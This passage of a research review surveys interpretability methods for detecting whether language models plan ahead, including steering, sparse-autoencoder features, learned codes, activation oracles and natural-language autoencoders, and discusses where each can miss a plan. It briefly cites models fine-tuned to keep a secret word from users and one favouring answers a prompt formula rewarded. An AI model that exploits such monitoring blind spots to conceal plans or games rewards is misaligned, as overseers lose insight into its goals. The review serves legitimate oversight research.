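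The tests of the middle words also differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed both the cue and the steering, so their test could detect even a slight preference for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model chose the last word. The steering could then produce the new rhyme after either version of the line, which might hide a modest advantage of the steered version. Their data show signs of such an effect, since steering changed the second line earlier than random sampling did in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. A small preference that arises in the last few words would pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's, and could fairly be called common but short-range.

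The studies of agreement reached different results for a simpler reason, which is that they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen counted correct articles, and their smallest models never wrote "an". Maar and colleagues measured whether steering shifted the balance between "a" and "an". They also used questions that small models could answer, and their prompt included two worked answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which showed the model that both articles were possible. A noun's weak influence can shift the balance towards "an" without overcoming the default of "a".

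Steering strength can also differ between models, even with the same multiplier. Jacopin measured the type of vector used by Maar and colleagues in three models and found that, with the same multiplier, its length ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Some variation is expected because models differ in the size of their activations, but it makes ranking models by steering effect less reliable than comparing two positions within one model.

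Size alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than Gemma 2 9B, but only the smaller model responds to newline steering or patching. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan. If a model writes "a" where the text has "an", training corrects the error and supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, which they suggest may encourage planning.

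The best models of 2026 are much stronger than any of these. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end its couplet with "rabbit" before it reaches that word, according to text descriptions decoded from its activations. This fits the earlier finding for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like a probe score, though, such a description is evidence that the activations contain the plan, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

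### What a fixed slot leaves out

The target in these tasks is a single word, which comes one or two tokens after the decision in the agreement tasks and about eight tokens after it in the couplets. In a story, a writer who has decided that Anna will turn down a job abroad may need several pages to reach that ending, and can word it in many ways. Even within a couplet, the exact word is harder to control than the sound. Maar and colleagues tried to make models end a line in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, by steering at the newline. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

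The investigators also knew which positions to probe. A couplet has a natural place to store the rhyme, between the cue and the line that needs it, and the rhyme comes at the end of that line. An essay has no position at which its conclusion must already be settled. An investigator could probe every paragraph break, but finding nothing would not rule out a plan stored elsewhere.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same time, and it could fall back on one when the other was suppressed. This shows that it held two candidates, but not that it compared them by working out how each line would read and choosing the better one.

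A model that prepares for a rhyme may not have a general ability to plan. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and suggest that models learn to plan separately for each common task. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry most of the rhyme information in the couplets they examined, but these heads contribute little when the model answers questions. Most prose has no constraint as regular as rhyme, so a model may never have learned a comparable mechanism for it, or may have learned a quite different one.

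## Finding planned content with learned features and codes

Researchers know which word to look for in couplets and agreement tasks, but not in ordinary prose. Two methods learn categories from the activations, so researchers don't have to choose labels first. One learns features, which usually have readable names, and the other learns numbered codes without names.

### Splitting an activation into features

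An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and most of them have no clear meaning on their own. The usual explanation is that a network represents many more things than it has numbers, so each thing gets a direction in activation space rather than a number to itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

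z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The list z has one entry per feature, which gives the feature's strength, and the function f sets most entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The loss requires no labels. Its first term penalises poor reconstruction, its second penalises having many active features, and the constant λ sets the balance between them.

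A transcoder has the same form, but it receives the input of a layer's perceptron and predicts the perceptron's output. In an ordinary perceptron, the effect of one feature on a later one changes with the input, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that transcoders make such connections simpler to compute. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features in their agreement and rhyme experiments.

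Researchers name a feature either by looking at the texts that activate it most or by projecting its direction onto the vocabulary. The second method, called the logit lens, reuses the model's last step, which scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output weights. Applying this step to a feature's direction gives the tokens that the feature would promote if it reached the output unchanged. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a Gemma-2 feature whose top five tokens are all forms of "hair". When Arad et al. strengthened this feature, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess.

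### A test for planned tokens

Nainani, Watts and colleagues built a planning test on features in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. A text of 100 tokens then has about 43 million combinations of feature and position, far too many to test one by one. Their procedure narrows the search separately for each token that the model is about to write:

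1. **Isolate the circuit.** Estimate how much each feature contributes to the next token, and keep the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction when all other features are zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. **Keep features that write towards a later token.** Project each remaining feature onto the vocabulary, and keep it if its top tokens include one that the model goes on to write later. Group the features that share a layer, a position and a later token. A group has about 50 members on average.
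3. **Suppress the group.** Subtract its directions from the activation and let the model continue. The group passes if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token no longer appears.
4. **Find the earliest moment.** Work backwards to the first position where suppression still removes the later token.

Features that pass steps 2 and 3 count as planning. If the features for a token matter only immediately before the model writes it, the case counts as improvisation.

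The researchers repeat the test in step 3 at every token, so it doesn't exclude a plan just because the plan leaves the next word unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude's couplet, the line still began "His hunger was" and changed only after that. The plan would fail the test at "His" and pass it at "like".

The investigator doesn't have to name a target, since step 2 compares each feature with everything the model later wrote. But that comparison can't be made until the text is finished. Nainani and colleagues suggest that a live monitor could look for features that promote tokens absent from the prompt, but they leave this to future work.

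#### Sorting by the second element

One of their programming problems is to write a function that sorts a list of school subjects and marks by mark. Python counts from zero, so the mark is element 1 of each pair. The model had written `return sorted(marks` and was about to write `, key=lambda x: x[1])`, which makes Python sort by element 1. Features that promote "1" were already active at the word "sorted".

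| Check | Without intervention | With "1" suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | Comma | Closing bracket |
| Tokens in between | `key=lambda x: x[` | None, since the function ends |
| Later token "1" | Appears | Does not appear |

The altered code, `sorted(marks)`, puts the subjects in alphabetical order and fails the problem's tests. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model writes the comma because it plans to write "1" later.

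The three checks are not independent here. Once the model closes the bracket, it no longer writes the tokens in between or the "1", so any disturbance that ends the statement early would pass all three. Replacing the "1" features with features for "2" would be a more convincing test. A model that was planning should then still write the comma but end with `x[2]`.

### Planning on 13 problems, improvising on 11

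In the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed both tests at any word. The circuit for "habit" contained features for speech sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" itself had an effect only at the last token.

For programming, Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 problems the model could solve from a standard collection of basic Python exercises. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 have no clear label, so the share of problems on which the model plans could be between 22% and 82%.

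Some of the unclear cases fall into a category that they call "can't say", for two reasons:

- **The later token is already in the prompt.** In a problem about filtering a list, features promoted the coming word "for", and suppressing them changed the code. But "for" also appeared in the code above, so the features may just have recorded what the model had read.
- **Suppression produces nonsense.** When the researchers suppressed a planned minus sign in one problem, the model wrote line after line of quotation marks. In another, suppressing an opening bracket led to endless repetitions of "the". The later token did disappear, but so did everything else.

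The first rule would exclude much prose. If a user asks whether Anna should accept a job abroad, the prompt already contains "accept", so a planned answer that ends by advising her to accept would be labeled "can't say".

The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If the labels had nothing to do with its six failures, all six would fall among the planning problems about 1.3% of the time. So the labels seem to track a difference between the problems, though it may only be that the planning problems are harder.

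The best causal evidence comes from a mistake the base model made when computing the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The model had active features for the "2" in this formula and for a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula containing the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. This is good evidence because a crude disturbance is much less likely to repair broken code than to break working code.

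#### A plan before the problem

The tetrahedral example also exposes a flaw in the test. Nainani and colleagues report that the instruction-trained model was planning the "2" as early as the word "find" in the prompt "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". At that word, the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find. Its activation there would be identical for any prompt with the same opening words, so it cannot contain a plan for the factor n + 2.

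Suppression at this point must have worked in some other way, perhaps by interfering with how the model read the task. The model may still have planned the "2" later, but passing both tests does not guarantee that a feature encodes a plan. In addition, the main text says that the researchers suppressed "2", while the appendix lists "1". If the appendix is right, this is another "can't say", because "1" was already in the prompt.

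In this example and in the sorting problem, the earliest "planning" feature was in the model's first layer. Arad and colleagues give a reason to distrust such features. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, including the 2-billion-parameter one. In the first half of the layers, a feature's top tokens often matched the words that activated it, but strengthening the feature hardly promoted those tokens. One early feature responds to the word "primary" and has "primary" as its top token. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". An early feature whose top token is "1" may likewise represent the input rather than an upcoming "1".

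Nainani and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how often suppression passes the test by accident. In Hanna and Ameisen's agreement experiments, setting random features to zero sometimes made the model choose the wrong article. Boosting is the more specific test because it worked only with the noun features.

### Plans that are not words

The most restrictive assumption is in step 2, where a plan must appear as a vocabulary item. Suppose the model has planned for Anna to turn down the job. The ending might be worded as "declined", "stayed" or "tore up the letter", and the plan need not promote any of these words halfway through the story.

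This could affect the couplet result. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme with separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. The test would label such a feature in Gemma "neither", even if the model had stored the sound in advance to choose its last word. So the features alone cannot establish that Gemma improvises. Jacopin's patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B supports that conclusion better, because replacing the whole activation at the newline hardly ever changed the rhyme.

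Hanna and Ameisen use a looser rule, which counts a feature if it promotes the planned word or its start, or if the word appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. The second criterion doesn't use the logit lens. In their Spanish task, the features responded to the planned noun in English, so this rule could still miss a feature for "octopus" if the investigator searched only for "pulpo".

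The logit lens also assumes that intermediate activations use the same directions as the output vocabulary. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this assumption the method's main limitation. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested a related assumption with function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as giving a word's past tense. Nadaf computed each vector by subtracting the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them, and tried 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time had incoherent top tokens under the logit lens.

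In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked even though the logit lens could rarely recover the answer from the unsteered model's activations at any layer. A small nonlinear probe could recover it in five of those ten. These vectors encode instructions rather than plans, so they don't prove that the logit lens misses plans. But a plan to refuse a request or end a story sadly is arguably more like an instruction than a word, so the logit lens might miss it too.

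*VASAE* (2026) trains dictionaries whose directions stay close to those of vocabulary items. This makes features easier to name, but it builds in the assumption that they correspond to vocabulary items. Hanna and Ameisen propose a different approach for hidden goals that no single token would reveal. They suggest finding a direction for a broad action, such as refusing, and tracing which features contribute to it. They would find that direction with a probe or a difference between average activations, so someone would again have to choose the label.

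### What the dictionary misses

A plan can also go unnoticed because the dictionary has no feature for it. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders recover known directions, using artificial activations of 100 numbers built from 3,200 such directions. In the more realistic of two settings, some directions were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones in each case. A feature for one particular plan, such as a story ending in a shipwreck, would presumably be rare.

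A dictionary's features are not necessarily units that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with key parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored about as well as fully trained dictionaries on how easily the features could be interpreted (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72). Being able to name a feature or make a successful edit with it is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses that feature.

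Transcoders may recover features better than sparse autoencoders do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a network whose true features the researchers knew, and transcoders scored higher on every measure. The sparse autoencoders' closest matches to the true features had an average similarity of only 0.37 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect.

Transcoders can still miss a plan. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's multilayer perceptrons with a type of transcoder to make its computation easier to follow. The replacement matches the original model exactly only when extra terms called error nodes are added. These contain whatever the features fail to reconstruct, as *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* explains. A plan in an error node would affect the output without appearing as a labelled feature.

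### Compressing activations into codes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave up names in order to include all the activations in a block, such as every layer but the last at every token of the prefix. They use a vector-quantised autoencoder, which compresses a block in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns the block into a short vector r.
2. The method compares r with a codebook, a learned list of vectors e_1, …, e_K, and picks the nearest. The number of that entry is the block's code.
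3. A decoder network tries to reconstruct the whole block from the chosen entry alone.

Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the codebook entries distinct and in use, while the language model stays frozen. In one task, the method reduced each prefix block, which averaged about 135,000 numbers, to one of 256 codes. A second codebook reduced each last-layer activation to one of 64 codes.

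Each text then has a code A for its prefix and a code B for a later activation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ_a Σ_b p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of texts with the pair of codes a and b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares with code a and with code b. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

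Suppose there are only two codes of each kind, and 100 texts give these counts:

| | Later code 1 | Later code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefix code 1** | 40 | 10 |
| **Prefix code 2** | 10 | 40 |

Each code occurs in half the texts, so if the prefix and later codes were unrelated, every pair would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mutual information is

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

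The measure would be zero if all four counts were 25, and 1 bit if the prefix code always determined the later code. Swapping the names of the codes doesn't change it, so it can be computed without knowing what the codes mean.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each mutual information value by the largest in the same comparison. If the counts for a more distant token were 30, 20, 20 and 30, the mutual information would be 0.029 bits, about a tenth of the first value. But guesses from the prefix code would still be right 60% of the time, compared with 80% before and 50% by chance. Mutual information can therefore fall more steeply than the accuracy of guesses.

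They checked the method on pairs of activations constructed to have known mutual information. The estimates ranked the pairs correctly at every codebook size and came closer to the true values as the codebook grew. They compare estimates only within a single experiment, because the absolute values depend on the number of codes and on how much detail the compression discards.

#### How far ahead the prefix is informative

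For the planning experiments, they trained small language models from scratch on two artificial tasks. One was to continue strings of symbols that obey a grammar, and the other was to find a path through a network. A simplified path problem looks like this:

1 9, 7 2, 9 5, 1 3, 3 7, 5 2:

Each pair of numbers is a link. The path must run from 1 to 2, so both "1 9 5 2" and "1 3 7 2" are correct. The real problems also contain false routes that leave 1 but never reach 2.

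| Task | Information shared by the prefix and later activations |
|---|---|
| Grammar | Falls to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens |
| Short paths (two nodes to find) | Higher for the second node than for the first |
| Long paths (four nodes to find) | Stays fairly high for all four nodes |

The planning horizon, the distance over which the prefix stays informative about later activations, therefore depends on the task. Ordinary probes trained on the grammar task, using a larger model, were clearly better than chance only for the next token, so the codes showed a gradual decline that the probes did not detect.

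For short paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. There may be a simpler explanation. The goal has only two links, one for each correct route, while the start has at least four. Scanning the list for a 2 narrows the last node before the goal to two candidates without finding a path. The later activation can also draw directly on the prompt through attention, so it may share information with the prefix without using a plan stored there. The researchers do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

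For a model trained on web text, they measured which parts of the prefix share the most information with the activation that determines the next token. The last layers and the most recent tokens shared the most, though earlier layers and tokens still shared some. They did not run the horizon test on prose.

#### The route not taken

Sampling cannot show whether a model represents an option it doesn't choose, but codes give some evidence of this. Every path problem had two correct routes that shared no intermediate nodes, and at least one false route. For the problems the model solved, the researchers measured how much information the prefix code carried about the correct route the model did not write, and divided this by the information it carried about a false route. A ratio above 1 means the code carries more information about the unused correct route than about the false one.

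They compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training, which rewards a model for predicting several coming tokens at once.

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations distinguish the unused solution from a dead end. The 7.60 for short paths and the 1.45 for long paths measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that the model represents alternatives five times more weakly on long paths. For short paths, the researchers gave each whole route a code. Long paths have too many possible routes for this, so they measured the information about each node separately and averaged the results.

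The ratios also don't show that the model compared the two correct routes. A network could spread a marker backwards from the goal, marking the nodes on both correct routes and none on the false ones, and then follow any marked route. Its ratio would be well above 1 even though it never compared the two.

### Names or coverage

| | Sparse features | Learned codes |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Usually readable, sometimes misleading | None |
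| Coverage | Only what the dictionary captures | The whole block goes in, but most detail is lost |
| Result for a single text | Yes | No, only averages over many texts |
| Causal test | Suppress or boost a feature | None in this study |
| Used on | Code and couplets by an existing model | Artificial tasks, with models trained for them |

Codes can miss a plan because they lose much of the information in the activations. One of 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits. The reconstruction error for prefix blocks was 47% of the size of the original activations in the grammar task, 59% for long paths and 75% for short ones. The codebook keeps whatever helps most with reconstruction, and a plan may be a small part of an activation. A low score could mean that the model has no plan or that the compression removed it.

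Researchers could combine the methods by using codes to find the kinds of text in which the prefix is informative about distant tokens, then using features to examine individual cases. For an essay, this would at least narrow down where to look, but someone would still have to work out what the features there represent.

Neither method supplies rules like Sokoban's, where a position and a move determine the next position. An investigator who knows which features are active still has to run the model to find out which ones will be active after the next word. One could count how often one code follows another, but a code and the next sentence need not determine the next code, because the codebook groups similar activations rather than prefixes with the same possible futures.

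## Decoding activations into descriptions of what comes next

A language model can decode an activation into a sentence, such as "the next paragraph will discuss the cost of cycling", rather than into features or codes. An investigator can then compare the sentence with what the model under study goes on to write. This removes the need for fixed classes, such as the four animals in the story task, but the investigator has to judge whether the sentence matches the text and whether the activation actually contained that information.

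### Moving an activation into another prompt

The simplest decoder is the model itself. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general recipe:

1. Run a model on a source prompt and save the activation at one layer and position.
2. Run the same model, or another one, on a target prompt, and insert the saved activation at a chosen layer and position.
3. Read what the model writes.

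The logit lens is a special case of this method, and so is Future Lens, which moved an activation into prompts like "Tell me something about". Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the method to predict next tokens, extract facts and study how a model processes context, but not to look for plans.

The method needs no training, but its results depend heavily on the target prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) inserted activations from scientific documents into Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the target prompt asked for the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty. When the prompt was "The following is a scientific abstract", the continuation contained some information about the topic, though 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. A failed decoding is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the information.

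### Reading the next paragraph at a blank line

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole paragraphs. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to a million texts from prompts that specified a title, some topics and a length, and took the activations at the blank line between two paragraphs, which the model reads as one token. They count content as planned if a decoder can recover it from these activations before the model writes it. This is a weaker standard than Hanna and Ameisen's because it doesn't require the activations to cause what the model writes.

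They built two decoders:

- **Continuation decoder:** They insert the activations from every layer into a copy of the model whose prompt is just a blank line. The copy then writes up to 128 tokens.
- **Autoencoder decoder:** A linear map, trained on 100,000 paragraphs, converts the activations into a vector of 1,024 numbers. SONAR, an existing system that turns text into vectors and back, converts this vector into a paragraph.

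For comparison, the model also wrote from the blank prompt with no inserted activations, or with the first few tokens of the real paragraph. It also regenerated the paragraph from the whole preceding text, which shows how similar two samples from the same prefix are. The table gives the average embedding similarity to the real paragraph, where 1 is a perfect match, and three results from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini.

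| Condition | Similarity | Related subject or closer | At least basic shared details | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| First 5 tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| First 10 tokens revealed | – | 51% | – | – |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

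Pochinkov and colleagues estimate that the activations provide about 5–10 tokens of lookahead. By this they mean that the decoders' paragraphs resemble the real one about as closely as paragraphs written from its first 5–10 tokens, not that the decoders recover those tokens. The estimate depends on how resemblance is measured. With a different embedding model, the continuation decoder scored 0.33, well below the 0.44 for five revealed tokens.

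The larger problem is that the prompt already gave the title and topics. In one example, the real paragraph began by saying that understanding your migraine triggers is the first step towards managing your symptoms. The autoencoder decoder wrote that understanding your "migraine disorders" is a key to managing them. Anyone who knew the article was about migraines might have written the same. The conditions that reveal a few tokens also hide the prompt, so a decoder could beat them by recovering only the topic. No condition supplied the topic without also letting the model compute its usual activations.

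A timing experiment suggests that the blank line carries information specific to the next paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture, and decoded the activations at each token around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. Because the researchers chose the topics, the experiment shows only when an assigned topic appears in the activations. It doesn't show when the model selects what to write.

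Decoding a whole document worked less well. Another linear map, trained to produce an outline from the activations at the end of the prompt, got the subject at least moderately close in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, came out as one about "small-scale dinosaurs".

### How a template can score well

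One example shows why free text is hard to score. The real paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The continuation decoder wrote a template saying that the conference had brought together leading experts, with blanks for the year, place and field. The autoencoder decoder described a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019.

To compare two texts by embedding similarity, an embedding model turns them into vectors a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

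cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and few of those numbers have a simple meaning. But suppose there were only three. The first measures how much the text reads like a conference report. The second is positive for poetry and negative for law, and the third is positive for Toronto and negative for other cities. The real paragraph's embedding is (3, 2, 1), and the embedding of a report on a law conference in Oslo is (3, −2, −1). The last row of the table adds an invented description that is short but accurate.

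| Description | Vector | Similarity to the real paragraph | Similarity to the Oslo report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with blanks | (3, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Poetry conference in Cologne | (3, 2, −1) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| "Poets met in Toronto" | (0, 2, 1) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 |

The template beats the accurate description because most of the score comes from sounding like a conference report. Subtracting the similarity to a different report puts the accurate description ahead. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* similarly scores a description decoded from two papers by how much more similar it is to the papers than they are to each other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets a baseline for reconstructed activations by comparing them with activations they were not meant to match.

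A judge model can also score too generously. Pochinkov and colleagues' judge rated subject match from −1 to 4 and details from −1 to 3. Read literally, these scales could give the Cologne paragraph a 3 for having the same subject and a 1 for sharing basic details. The template might get a 1 or a 2 for subject, where 2 means "related". Neither scale deducts points for the wrong city or year. An investigator could instead ask the judge to pick the real continuation from several conference reports, a task the template would not help with.

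### Decoders trained to answer questions

A trained decoder can answer a specific question about an activation. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of a model to do this on 16,732 examples, 4,670 of them about goals. Another language model wrote instructions for the target model, such as "talk like a pirate", along with questions and answers about the resulting behaviour. Some questions were about text the target model had yet to write. In part of the data, the decoder received activations only from the user's message, which the target model had read after the instruction. These activations could therefore contain traces of the instruction but not its words.

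The correct answers come from the instruction rather than from knowledge of the model's internals, so a "goal" in this dataset is something the prompt told the model to do.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such decoders need the activations at all. The questions asked for facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trained decoder and the ordinary model, which was given the text and the question, were both right 64% of the time. With Ministral-8B, the decoder was right 61% of the time and the ordinary model 68%. Patchscopes scored 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral, even though it was marked correct if its answer at any layer was right.

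They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. When the ordinary Llama was given only this reconstruction, it again averaged 64%. So a decoder could succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, a shortcut that researchers call text inversion. In another experiment, the decoder knew facts that the target model did not, and it often gave its own answers. The same shortcut would work for plans, since a decoder that recovers the first half of a story can guess the ending.

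*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits decoding into two explicit steps. One model reconstructs the text from the activation, and another answers questions using only the reconstruction. This makes errors easier to trace, but the method recovers text the original model has already processed, not its plans for later text.

#### Secret words and coming numbers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples. In around 600,000 of them, the decoder had to produce up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the position of the activations. The rest came from Pan and colleagues' dataset and from seven sets of yes-or-no questions on topics such as sentiment.

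Their closest test to planning used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to help the user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The decoder, trained only on the original model's activations, named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. A secret word shapes later text, as a plan does. But each model's word is the same in every conversation, and fine-tuning may make it unusually easy to find, so the result is weak evidence about whether a decoder could find the planned ending of a particular story.

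The results were poor on ordinary models. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3 models arithmetic problems and asked the decoder which number would come next. It answered "10" or "12" whether the correct number was 138 or −8369. When asked about written reasoning, it gave answers that were too vague to be useful 49.4% of the time. For example, it said that the model was "uncertain about its calculations".

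They also placed identical sentences in two contexts, one with all the information needed to solve a problem and one without. The activations differed because the contexts differed, but the decoder gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. It did better at predicting the next tokens of the reasoning, a task close to its training, with an F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.30 for a language model given only the tokens at the same positions.

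#### Questions about the unseen half

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training questions to target later text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half. The answer was supposed to be hard to guess from the words of the first half but plausibly present in its activations. The new questions alone raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Combined with other changes, such as reading five layers instead of one, they raised it to 0.435.

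In one of their tests, the task was to explain why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. Even the original decoder scored 2.10 out of 5 when it read the activations at the last 50 tokens, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored when it read the full text. The decoder scored only 1.26 when it read the final activation alone. The relevant information may therefore be spread over many positions, and a decoder that reads only one could miss it.

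This is weaker evidence of information beyond the text than it looks, because the ordinary Qwen3-8B had no training on such questions. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a version that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the decoder. They consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If it holds up, the decoder would be no better than reading the text for predicting what a model will do, though it could still show where information is stored.

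Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree helps filter out random guesses. On a secret-word test, the decoder was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This filter doesn't remove a consistent bias, since a decoder that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would pass it.

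### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Natural-language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the verbaliser is rewarded for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover h more accurately. After training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

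The two copies first learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser therefore learned from the start to write forecasts, so a forecast in one of its descriptions may partly reflect this training.

#### Editing the description

Researchers can also steer the model by editing a description. At the end of the carrot couplet's first line, the verbaliser's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation included both "rabbit" and "habit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the newline. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its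 most common endings. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is causal evidence, but adding "mouse" might just make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with random steering vectors. The edit did not mention any particular answer, so it seems to have changed something the model used to choose one. However, the model's original preference for even numbers was fragile and did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

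A better test of forecasting came from early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian example, references to Russian began before any plausible cue in the prompt. But the researchers chose conversations where the model had switched languages, so the result doesn't show how often the descriptions mention a language when no switch follows.

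#### A good reconstruction can have a false description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. If the verbaliser always writes "rabbit" when the model reads comic verse, the reconstructor can learn that "rabbit" stands for comic verse and rebuild the activation well, even though the model has no plan to mention a rabbit. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

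The descriptions often contain false details. Those of the carrot couplet even quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased under this kind of training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. A different training objective kept most of the improvement and limited the increase in unsupported details.

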